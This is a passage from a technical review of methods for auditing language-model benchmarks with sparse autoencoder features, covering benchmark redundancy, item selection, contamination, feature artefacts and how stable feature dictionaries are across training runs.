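Some of that difference probably comes from size, since the full MATH test set has 5,000 problems, 3.8 times as many as GSM8K. But extra items usually add fewer and fewer new features, so if MATH's problems were no more varied than GSM8K's, they should activate less than 3.8 times as many features. The team is therefore probably right that MATH activates a broader range. The 63% figure is harder to interpret because a larger footprint contains more of any other footprint by chance. Comparing 1,000 items from each benchmark would give a fairer figure.

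The overlaps among other benchmarks look sensible. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA activate between 56% and 68% of the features of TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems. The coding benchmarks EvalPlus, MBPP and MultiPL-E form a tight cluster. This cluster is a weak test of the method, since EvalPlus and MultiPL-E reuse problems from MBPP and HumanEval. Comparing the benchmarks' texts would very probably reveal the same cluster.

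To see whether overlap predicts scores, the team compared all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks. For each pair, it divided the number of shared features by the size of the smaller footprint, and calculated how closely the models' scores on the two benchmarks correlated. Across the pairs, these two quantities had a Pearson correlation of 0.684 and a Spearman correlation of 0.607.

The team suspected that differences in models' general ability were obscuring a closer relationship between feature overlap and score similarity, since longer training and greater model size tend to raise all scores together. They therefore used partial correlations to remove what each benchmark's scores shared with MMLU scores. For example, if two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 with each other and each correlates at 0.9 with MMLU, the partial correlation is (0.9 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.47. After this adjustment, the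 Pearson correlation between feature overlap and score similarity rose from 0.684 to 0.755, and the Spearman correlation rose from 0.607 to 0.713.

This is better evidence than the analysis of single benchmarks, because item count is less likely to make two benchmarks' scores rise and fall together. But the sample is only 28 pairs of benchmarks. Even if the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 0.684 would run from about 0.42 to 0.84. They aren't independent, since each benchmark appears in seven of them. A few closely related coding benchmarks could also account for much of the correlation. The team also didn't compare feature overlap with text similarity. If embeddings of the items predicted score similarity equally well, nobody would need the tested model's features for this purpose.

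### Dropping GSM8K

The Qwen team infers from the 63% overlap that a set of benchmarks containing MATH could leave out GSM8K and lose little information about how models differ. The team doesn't report testing this, although it already had the scores it needed from running the 26 checkpoints on both benchmarks. It could have ranked the checkpoints with and without GSM8K, or tried to predict their GSM8K scores from their scores on the other benchmarks.

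The inference may well be correct for these checkpoints, but perhaps for a different reason. The team observes that GSM8K scores correlate highly with scores on many other benchmarks, including ones that share few features with it, and attributes this to general ability. If so, dropping GSM8K would change the overall ranking very little even if MATH were not in the set, and a stable ranking after its removal would be poor evidence for the feature measure.

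Removing GSM8K could also make some models harder to compare. Early checkpoints may solve some grade-school problems but almost no competition problems, so GSM8K could separate two of them when both would score near zero on MATH. MATH might activate every feature that GSM8K does and still be too hard to serve as a replacement. Feature overlap doesn't account for difficulty, which largely determines whether an item distinguishes one model from another.

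### Choosing items from past scores

Most methods for shrinking benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from scores. According to *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), methods that choose individual items rely mainly on how models have behaved on those items. Some use item response theory, statistical models from educational testing that estimate each item's difficulty and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Others use the models' confidence in their answers, their internal states, or a table of which models got which items right.

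*Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering* (Zhong, Yi and Ye, 2025) treats evaluating a new model like recommending films to a new customer. Older models correspond to existing customers, and test items to films. The method first selects items on which the older models' results vary most, such as those that half of them get right. It gives the new model some of these items, finds the older models with the most similar results, and then favours items that distinguish the new model from them. Finally, it estimates the new model's results on the remaining items from similar models and similar items.

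Such methods need past results, which a new or private benchmark doesn't have. Text and features are attractive because they are available from the first day, but someone has to show that items similar by either measure produce similar scores.

### Similar text and similar scores

Zhong and colleagues tested this with text embeddings before settling on models' past results. They took 187 tasks and 32 models, treated the results of the 21 oldest models as known, and estimated the other 11 models' scores from about a tenth of the items in each task, with a minimum of 20. They used k-means to cluster the items by either their text embeddings or the older models' results, then used the result on the item nearest each cluster's centre to represent the whole cluster. The average error in the estimated scores was 0.210 with text and 0.035 with past results. The average error in a model's rank was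 6.7 places with text and 2.9 with past results.

An error of 0.210 is suspiciously large. If scores run from 0 to 1, even 20 items picked at random should give an average error of no more than about 0.09. Choosing items by their text should therefore have done better than 0.210, even if the text had nothing to do with scores. Perhaps the items nearest the centres were unusually easy or hard, or something else in the set-up went wrong. Zhong and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't include random selection in the comparison.

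They also plotted distance in text against distance in results for one MMLU task, found no obvious relationship, and concluded that the two spaces are not aligned. The plot is weak evidence for such a general claim because it contains only pairs of nearest neighbours in text. These pairs are all fairly similar, so the plot covers a narrow range of text distances, which makes any relationship harder to see. A plot of all pairs for several tasks would be more informative.

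*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* gives examples of two kinds of similarity between items in GSM8K. It measures text redundancy by multiplying the embeddings of two items, and ranking redundancy by correlating many models' results on them. The two problems with the most similar text are both about three lockers. One gives the size of Peter's locker, 5 cubic inches, and asks for the size of Timothy's, which is eight times as big. The other gives the size of Timothy's, 24 cubic inches, and asks for the size of Peter's. The two problems with the most similar results have almost nothing in common in their stories. One asks how many gold and silver pesos two friends have together, and the other asks for a pupil's points on a history test with three kinds of question.

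An embedding would probably not have put the pesos problem next to the history test problem. Both need several steps of arithmetic, but so do most items in GSM8K, and it would be hard to predict from their text that models' results on them would match so closely. Some of the match may be luck, since GSM8K has more than 860,000 pairs of items and the most similar pair is bound to look impressive. The paper doesn't report how similar models' results were on the locker problems, so we can't tell from its examples whether their similar text went with similar results.

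The paper's method, EssenceBench, discards an item if it is too similar to an earlier one by either measure. It then runs a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate subsets and keeps those that best reproduce the full scores. Discarding similar items first reduced the error on GSM8K, mostly for small subsets. But the researchers tested both filters together, so the gain may have come entirely from removing items with similar results.

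Their comparison with random selection is more revealing. The errors below are in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Items kept | Random | Chosen by perplexity | EssenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 | 3.69 | 4.19 | 2.77 |
| HellaSwag | 50 | 2.57 | 2.98 | 2.26 |
| HellaSwag | 500 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| MMLU | 50 | 3.50 | 8.03 | 2.41 |
| MMLU | 500 | 1.17 | 6.78 | 0.60 |

The fourth column gives the error for items chosen by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion with about 10,000 items, 50 random items did nearly as well as the 50 that EssenceBench chose. Most of the reduction in test size there is therefore possible with random items, and choosing them carefully adds only a little. On MMLU, choosing items by perplexity did much worse than choosing them at random, even with 500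 items. Selecting items by a property of their text can evidently introduce a bias that a larger subset doesn't remove.

### Selection on similarity graphs

*Consistent and Distinctive* tests text-based selection on a larger scale, with 66 models, six embedding models and four benchmarks. Each prompt becomes a point in a graph, and lines join certain pairs. An algorithm looks for the largest set of prompts with no lines between them. If the lines joined similar prompts, this set would contain no near-duplicates.

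The paper's written rule does the opposite. It joins two prompts if the *distance* between their embeddings is at or above a threshold, which leaves prompts that are close together unjoined. In some places the paper describes the selected prompts as maximally diverse, and in others as mutually similar. The experiments may have used the intended rule, but the description leaves this unclear.

Under either rule, the rankings stayed similar to the full ranking. Rankings from subsets averaging 70 prompts had an average Spearman correlation of 0.905 with it, and those from subsets averaging 429 prompts reached 0.992. Agreement was weakest on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the correlation averaged about 0.92 across all thresholds, compared with 0.99 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The paper attributes the weaker agreement to instruction following itself, for which similar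 text is a poorer guide to similar performance.

A simpler explanation is that the models' scores are closer together on IFEval, where they range from 57% to 95%, than on MMLU-Pro, where they range from 17% to 90%. If the models were spread evenly over these ranges, 70 items chosen at random, without using their text, would give a correlation of roughly 0.92 on IFEval and 0.97 on MMLU-Pro. Real models bunch together, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why it is essential to compare with random subsets of the same size, which the main results don't do.

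The paper also treats disagreement with the full ranking as a possible advantage. If a benchmark contains too many chemistry questions, removing some of them should change how models rank. That is reasonable, but it means that either result can be counted in the method's favor, since agreement is taken as efficiency and disagreement as the correction of a bias. Showing that a new ranking is better would require comparing it with an outside standard, such as results on a separate and carefully balanced set of questions.

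### Similar items and equivalent items

Training experiments can also test whether similar items are interchangeable. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) distinguish semantic duplicates of a test item from items that merely resemble it. Semantic duplicates may be worded quite differently, but they share the same underlying problem, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

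They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, by cosine similarity and had a language model judge the closest matches. Even above a similarity of 0.8, only 60% to 85% of the matches were duplicates. An auditor who removed every item above that threshold would therefore often remove one that was a different problem.

The team then split each of three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on versions of one half. MuSR tests reasoning about long stories, MBPP consists of short programming tasks, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy on the other half, for which the team added no duplicates:

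| Extra training | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 46.4% | 36.9% |
| Exact copies of the first half | 87.3% | 48.8% | 43.4% |
| Semantic duplicates of the first half | 86.0–87.9% | 53.6% | 28.4–36.8% |
| Most similar non-duplicates | 65.3–68.6% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points, while similar items that weren't duplicates made almost no difference. On MBPP, the gap was smaller but in the same direction, though each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't help, and similar items lowered accuracy considerably. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that topical similarity alone doesn't explain the gains.

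The comparison is imperfect because the similar items came from Olmo 3's training data, so the model had probably already learned what it could from them. For MuSR, even the closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.4, and the team found nothing resembling a MuSR problem among them. A fairer comparison would use newly written items that were as similar to the test items as the duplicates were but posed different problems.

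The MuSR result also suggests some redundancy within the benchmark. Training on one half improved performance on the other half just as much, although the two halves contain different problems. MuSR's items evidently share something a model can learn, perhaps a way of constructing the stories or a routine for solving them. The gain didn't carry over to TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scores close to chance there, so a small improvement in its reasoning might not show. On MBPP, training on exact copies of half the items raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and only 2.4 on the other, which suggests that its items are less interchangeable.

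Such training can also make a benchmark look more redundant than it was. The Olmo 3 data contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP test item and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues added duplicates of half of MuSR to training data at a realistic rate (four per test item in 10,000 training examples), three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than after clean training. If only some models on a leaderboard have trained on duplicates, those models will do better on items throughout the benchmark. A few items will then be enough to reproduce the ranking, even though the text of the items and the skills they were written to test haven't changed.

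### A test at equal size

The Qwen team could test the objection about size with data it already has. It could draw 150 items at random from each of the 17 benchmarks, recompute both redundancy measures, and repeat this many times. If the correlation stayed near 0.85, differences in item count could not be the cause. If it fell to 0.2, those differences would explain most of the original result.

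That would still leave open whether features identify *which* items to remove. To test this, someone could choose subsets of 50, 100 and 200 items from each benchmark in four ways: at random, by spreading them out in an embedding space, by covering as many features as possible, and by using the scores of older models. They should then use each subset to rank a new group of models from several companies, none of which were used in the selection. The group should include models of similar ability, because almost any subset can separate a very weak model from a very strong one.

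Features would have to outperform both random selection and text embeddings to be worth using. They wouldn't have to outperform past scores, because a new benchmark has none. Someone could use the same models to test whether GSM8K is redundant by removing it from the suite and comparing the change in ranking with the change from removing a benchmark of similar size that shares few features with the rest. If removing the low-overlap benchmark changed the ranking no more than removing GSM8K did, feature overlap would not be a good reason for dropping GSM8K.

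## Does a cluster mark a topic or an artefact?

Two items can activate the same features because they are about the same subject or because they share a template. An auditor who looks only at shared features can't tell which. The auditor may discover a pattern that nobody meant to put in the test set, or may mistakenly report that pattern as a topic. Similarly, prompt length may explain some of the groups in the embedding map of safety benchmarks.

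Jiang and colleagues built tools for finding such patterns in large text collections. They run every text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and extract its features with a Goodfire dictionary of 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have labels. After maximum pooling, they usually record only whether each feature is present in a text. They use the resulting feature lists to compare datasets, find features that occur together, group texts by a chosen property, and retrieve texts that have it.

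The reader model can differ from both the model that wrote the texts and the model being tested. This lets auditors study closed models, but the reader, like an outside text embedding, may make distinctions that the tested model doesn't. Its remaining advantage over an embedding is that each feature has a label an auditor can check.

### Comparing two datasets

To compare datasets A and B, Jiang and colleagues calculate how often each feature *c* occurs in each of them and subtract:

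difference(c) = n_A(c) / N_A − n_B(c) / N_B

Here n_A(c) is the number of texts in A that activate the feature, and N_A is the number of texts in A. A feature active in 300 of 500 texts in A and 50 of 500 in B has a difference of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The auditor then reads the labels of the features with the largest differences.

The team checked this on datasets with known differences. They compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and ordinary chatbot answers with versions in various tones, such as casual or sarcastic. GPT-5 judged how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related description and 0 otherwise. The features averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When the team instead asked GPT-5 to describe the main difference, its answers scored 0.90 and 0.78, so features had no clear advantage on these easy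 comparisons. The features' scores may also have been inflated, because the team told GPT-5 to use the closest match when a description listed several things. One good feature out of five may therefore have been enough to score 1.

The audit of the "organised" tone produced both an accurate and a misleading label for the same texts. The instruction for this tone was to lay out the answer as a list of frequently asked questions. One of the top features is labelled "Q/A transition points in educational content", which describes the layout well. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier post by Nick and Lily on the same project, lists another top feature for this tone as "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". Qt is a software toolkit, and the feature was presumably responding to the letter Q before each question. An auditor who trusted this label would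 wrongly report that the organised answers were about software.

Differences in item length can also produce false topics, because a feature counts as present in an item if it is active on even one token. Suppose a feature has a 0.5% chance of being active on any token, whatever the subject. It will be present in about 10% of items with 20 tokens and 63% of items with 200. A benchmark with long items will therefore seem to contain more of almost every topic. Cutting all the texts to the same length before comparing them would remove most of this effect.

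Jiang and colleagues report that comparing texts by their features takes between an eighth and a half as many tokens as having a language model compare them. For example, comparing three models with a group of other leading models took 3.5 million tokens with features and 25 to 28 million with the two language-model methods. Most of the saving comes from recording each text's features once and reusing them. The difference in monetary cost could be larger or smaller, because the feature method sends many of its tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model, while the alternatives mainly use Gemini 2.5 Flash.

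### Features that occur together

A comparison needs a second dataset, but an auditor can also look for odd combinations within one. Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly two features *i* and *j* go together with normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

NPMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] / (−log P(i, j))

P(i) is the share of texts that activate *i*, and P(i, j) is the share that activate both *i* and *j*. The numerator compares how often the two features co-occur to how often they would by chance. Dividing by −log P(i, j) keeps the result between −1 and 1, where 0 means the features are independent and 1 means they always occur together.

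Here are some invented counts for a benchmark of 1,000 items:

| Items with *i* | Items with *j* | Items with both | Expected by chance | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.004 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the first row, *i* might be a feature for chemistry and *j* one for the answer option "none of the above". They occur together 15 times as often as chance predicts, so the NPMI is log 15 / −log 0.03, or 2.71 / 3.51. Whoever wrote the chemistry questions may have used that option often. The third row shows that two rare features can get the highest possible score from only two items, so Nick and Lily leave out very rare features, as well as very common ones. In the last row, *i* is present in every item, perhaps because they all end with the same instruction. Its NPMI with every other feature is 0, so only a comparison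 with another dataset would reveal it.

A dictionary of this size has about 2.1 billion pairs of features, and many of the strongest pairs are obvious, such as dogs and pets. To filter these out, Jiang and colleagues embed the labels and keep pairs that have a high NPMI but dissimilar labels, typically with a cosine similarity below 0.2. They also have a language model discard features whose labels concern only formatting, grammar or sentence structure. This step makes sense for studying subject matter, but an auditor looking for artefacts should skip it, because it discards the features most likely to mark them.

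To test the method, the team planted 10 machine-written texts among 990 documents from the Pile, a large text collection. They tried Croatian text with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in academic prose. Some of the remaining pairs matched the planted patterns. A language model that was given all 1,000 texts and could name up to ten correlations found the patterns only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

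A real audit would be harder, because Jiang and colleagues knew what they had planted. They counted a pair as relevant if its labels contained certain keywords, such as "Croatian" or "Slavic" for one feature and "emoji" for the other. An auditor without those keywords would have to notice the right pair in a list that also contains false leads. Nick and Lily report that candidate pairs often result from bad labels, or from a single token that activates both features. In their dictionary, 537 features share the label "Offensive request from the user", and another feature, labelled as about black holes, is simply active on the word "black". In a set of internet comments, such a label could make offensive remarks about race look like remarks about astronomy.

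Some correlations are real but result from the texts' source. In the Pile, features for questions and answers occur with features for software because many documents come from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A benchmark drawn from several sources could produce similar correlations, and an auditor might mistake a website's layout for an ability the benchmark tests.

### Grouping by a chosen property

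Ordinary embeddings tend to group texts by subject, which can hide a pattern in how the texts are written. Jiang and colleagues instead describe a property in words and keep only the features whose labels are closest to that description. They measure the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of kept features that both texts activate by the number that at least one activates. Suppose the thread problem activates features for percentages, thread and blue, and the socks problem activates those for percentages, socks and red. Their similarity is 1/5 if the auditor counts all of these features, and rises to 1 if the auditor keeps only the mathematical ones.

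This worked well on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they concerned the past, present or future. Features separated the paragraphs by each of these properties more precisely than dense embeddings did, which mostly grouped them by topic. But neither method recovered the human labels for sentiment or emotion in real tweets. A dictionary may, for instance, have many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, which can make sad texts look very different from one another.

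The team also grouped 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, keeping the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". To check the groups, a language model read a description of each one and assigned every solution to a group. The last column shows how many solutions in each group it put back in the same group:

| Method | Groups | Returned to the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Dense embeddings | Time and speed; money; counting objects | 42%, 94%, 98% |
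| Dense embeddings with an instruction to use reasoning style | Time; money; counting objects | 52%, 98%, 88% |
| Reasoning features | "First" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct solutions | 75%, 55%, 73% |

Only the feature method found groups unrelated to the subject of the problem, although these were less consistent than the best subject groups. Jiang and colleagues describe them as different reasoning approaches, but they may reflect only how different people like to write out their working. Two of the three descriptions refer to connecting words, and Ma and colleagues found that features that seem to represent reasoning often respond to such words. For example, "First find the cost, then subtract it" and "the cost is 5, so subtract it" could express the same reasoning.

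Film descriptions showed this even more clearly. With all the features included, the groups depended largely on whether a description opened with "A" or "An", a number, or a phrase such as "The story of". The accuracy figures printed for these groups match those for the dense embeddings in every row, probably because of a copying error, but the groups themselves still show that unfiltered features can group texts by their opening words.

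Retrieval, the fourth use, helps an auditor who suspects a pattern and wants to find every example of it. When the team searched for text in which a model was stuck in a repetitive loop, dense embeddings returned a document about loops, while features returned one that kept repeating the same French phrase. An auditor looking for badly formatted items would want the second kind of result.

### "I hope it is correct"

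Jiang and colleagues applied the correlation method to the training data of Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. In a sample of 10,000 prompts and responses, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompt correlated with features for hope in the response. When they read the texts, they found that responses to mathematics prompts contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The model that generated this part of the training data had been told to include it.

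The correlation didn't show whether Tulu had learned the habit or which property of the prompt triggered it. The team identified five properties that were common in prompts whose responses contained the phrase, then wrote new problems that varied such properties separately. Some problems had several parts, some had one part, and some had one part with information in a list. The team also varied whether the problem's character was named, unnamed or absent.

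Tulu did produce the phrase, especially for problems with several parts and a character, including some coding problems. Problems with one part and no character triggered it less. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, another model built on the same base, never produced it. The format of a problem mattered as well as its subject, but an auditor who had stopped at the correlation would probably have concluded that mathematics was the trigger.

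### A feature for full stops

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a single feature that distinguished human from ChatGPT text in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82, which means that it ranked a random pair of one human and one ChatGPT text correctly 82% of the time. The feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The team found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The spaces probably come more from how somebody prepared the files than from how people write.

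This result depended on last-token pooling. Almost every text contains a full stop, so with maximum pooling the feature would have been present in nearly all of them and distinguished very little. *Qwen-Scope* uses last-token pooling to compare benchmarks, so some differences between its footprints could come from how the items end, for instance with a question mark or "Answer:". An auditor could check this by giving all items the same ending and recording the features again.

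The artefact could be found without a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the model's activations, ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, and saw that it responded most to punctuation. The autoencoder's features made the discovery easier because tools for labelling them already existed, but the labels were sometimes wrong. One feature that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly had a label about the names of researchers.

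### Evidence from benchmark items

Most of these cases concern training data and model outputs. The GSM8K example uses benchmark material, but it groups the solutions rather than the questions.

Kantamneni and colleagues applied a feature to the items of CoLA, a benchmark of sentences that people have marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. The feature was active on ungrammatical text, including some sentences that the benchmark marks as grammatical. Most of those sentences did look ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority verdict differed from the official answer for 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes. An ordinary classifier also revealed the same problem. This is good evidence that a feature can help find errors in an answer key, but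 it doesn't show that features can find artefacts in the wording of items.

The best evidence of artefacts in benchmark items comes from a study that doesn't use sparse autoencoders. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model could answer questions about images and videos without seeing them. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had covered every question. On VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. More than half the answers to the benchmark's counting questions were "2". On CV-Bench, the gain was 13.1 points. Among its questions about which object is closer, 64 included books, and books were the right answer to 60 of them.

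On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the same training made almost no difference, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues attribute that score mainly to knowledge from the model's earlier training. A high score without the image therefore doesn't prove that the questions share a pattern that gives away the answers.

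Brown and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the suspect questions, using hand-written rules to remove 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while the score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. But the gap barely changed for models that had scored poorly without video. The rules also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the smaller benchmark tests a different mix of abilities. They warn that removing questions can create new patterns, and suggest that future work could rewrite questions or rebalance answers.

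### Confirming an artefact

Suppose a feature audit finds a cluster of 100 items labelled "careful analysis". The auditor should first read the items, including some that activate the feature only weakly, and compare them with similar items that don't activate it. All 100 may come from one source and begin with "Consider the following".

The auditor should then write a new label from these items and test it on others. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* for features that help identify AI-written text. A language model predicts from each label how strongly the feature is active on 50 documents. They keep the feature only if the rank correlation between predicted and actual strength is high enough. Their main threshold is 0.7.

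This filter can remove useful features along with badly labelled ones. With a general-purpose dictionary, it lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 88.9 to 80.9 on one set of new texts. With a dictionary adapted to the task, the score stayed at 92.2. An auditor shouldn't dismiss a suspicious cluster just because nobody can find a good label for its feature. An accurate label also doesn't establish that the pattern belongs in the test, since the label "begins with 'Consider the following'" could pass the filter with a perfect score.

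The next step is to rewrite the items without the pattern while keeping the problem, answer and difficulty the same. It also helps to add the pattern to unrelated items. Ma and colleagues tested in both directions on 248 features that had not responded to inserted words. For each feature, a language model wrote unrelated text that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test is very strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples. For a benchmark audit, the rate at which removing or adding the pattern changes the feature's activation would be more informative.

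Finally, the auditor should score several models on the original items, the rewritten items, and a control version that rewords each item but keeps the pattern. Without the control, a drop in score could just mean that a model had memorised the original wording, since any rewrite would then lower its score.

The number of items matters too. Suppose a model gets 12 of the 100 items right only with the pattern, and 4 right only without it. Removing the pattern lowers its score by 8 points, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time if the pattern had no effect. The auditor would need more items, or the same result in several models, before concluding that the pattern affects the scores.

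If scores drop only when the pattern is removed, they depend on it. Whether the pattern is an artefact then depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. An opening phrase is irrelevant to a test of analysis, but a story about socks may belong in a test of applying arithmetic to everyday situations. If scores don't change, the pattern isn't helping these models, though it may still have produced a cluster that an auditor would mistake for a topic.

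None of the benchmark feature audits described so far has gone through all these steps. Bohacek and colleagues came closest with their logic problem about Omar and Mahmoud, but they didn't rewrite the benchmark items that activated the feature.

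## Would another set of features give the same answer?

Bohacek and colleagues counted 314 features missing from ten benchmarks, and the Qwen team calculated that MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features. Both figures come from counting entries in a trained dictionary of features. Another training run on the same model would have produced different entries. If the counts change with the dictionary, they partly describe the dictionary rather than the benchmarks.

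### Same model, different features

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. For one part of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of their features. Features also differed between seeds across three language models, two datasets and several kinds of autoencoder. Even at equal sparsity, dictionaries trained with a penalty on total activation were more stable than those trained with the Top-k rule, which *Qwen-Scope* uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a practical way to break activations down and should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

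The features that change from run to run seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token, while unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. But the unstable features lie in regions of activation space that recur across seeds, so different runs often divide the same region into different features.

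This helps an auditor who wants to know roughly what a benchmark contains, but not one who wants to count features. A footprint gives every feature equal weight, however little it affects the model. Unstable features are often rare, so they are probably overrepresented in a list of missing features. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the distinct features from several seeds. Such a dictionary would be a better starting point for an audit.

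### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

More training data makes features more reproducible, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of autoencoder on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million. They paired the features one to one, first by the directions the encoder reads and then by the directions the decoder writes. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, where BatchTopK is a variant of the Top-k rule and ReLU is the older design with a penalty:

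| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to that of the full-data dictionaries at 5 million tokens, and it was closer at 25 million. A developer who checked only how well the BatchTopK autoencoder rebuilt the activations would have had little reason to suspect that 98% of its features would fail the stricter test.

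Having the same partner is weak evidence by itself that two features respond to the same thing. In one ReLU pair with a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, the small-data feature responds to medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner responds to mathematical expressions, code and lists. The average decoder similarity for BatchTopK at 5 million tokens was also in this range, at 0.45. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both features respond to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

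Even these figures may overstate how well dictionaries match. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. That would almost never happen by chance among thousands of features, so the dictionaries probably started training from the same random weights. Dictionaries that started from different weights would presumably match less well.

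The paper also proves that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree if four conditions hold. The runs must use the same training objective, their samples must represent the same population of activations, and training must come close to the best solution. The fourth condition, which is doubtful, is that only one set of features can be best.

Suppose a model reads only about blue thread, red thread, blue socks and red socks, and represents each combination as the sum of a colour direction and an object direction. One dictionary could have features for blue, red, thread and socks, and use two for each text. Another could have a feature for each of the four combinations, and use one for each text. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, and a Top-k rule that allows two active features doesn't favour either. But a benchmark with one question about blue thread and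 one about red socks would activate all four features in the first dictionary and only two in the second.

The choice of dictionary can change which of two benchmarks looks more varied. Suppose the model also reads about green things and buttons. Benchmark P asks about blue thread, red socks and green buttons, while benchmark Q asks about the four original combinations. With separate features for colours and objects, P activates six features and Q activates four. With one feature for each combination, P activates three and Q still activates four.

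### Merged and split features

The size of a dictionary affects what its features represent. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few features tends to merge properties that occur together. In one example, the autoencoder has a single feature to represent two properties, here called sport and football. Football occurs only with sport. Sport occurs alone in 30% of the activations, both occur in 10%, and neither occurs in the remaining 60%.

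If the feature represents sport alone, the autoencoder rebuilds the first group perfectly but misses football in the second, so the average squared error is 0.10. If the feature instead contains about 0.3 units of football for each unit of sport, the error falls to about 0.07. Training therefore favours the mixture, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. A stronger penalty on activation doesn't prevent it in this case. When two properties are negatively correlated, the feature for the first includes a negative amount of the second.

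To measure hedging in real language models, the researchers added 64 features to existing dictionaries, continued training, and checked how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. They tried dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features. Hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below, but every dictionary had some.

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes feature absorption worse. For example, a feature for American cities may not activate on text about New York or Detroit because each has its own feature. An auditor could then report that a benchmark neglects American cities even if half its questions are about New York.

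Merging and splitting can change a coverage figure by any amount. Take a mathematics benchmark that includes algebra but no geometry:

| Dictionary | Features covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for algebra, one for geometry | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| One feature for both | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Nine features for kinds of algebra, one for geometry | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| One feature for algebra, nine for kinds of geometry | 1 of 10 | 10% |

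The second dictionary does not show the gap at all. The third and fourth do, but their percentages mainly reflect which subject each dictionary divides more finely.

### Choosing a dictionary with SAEBench

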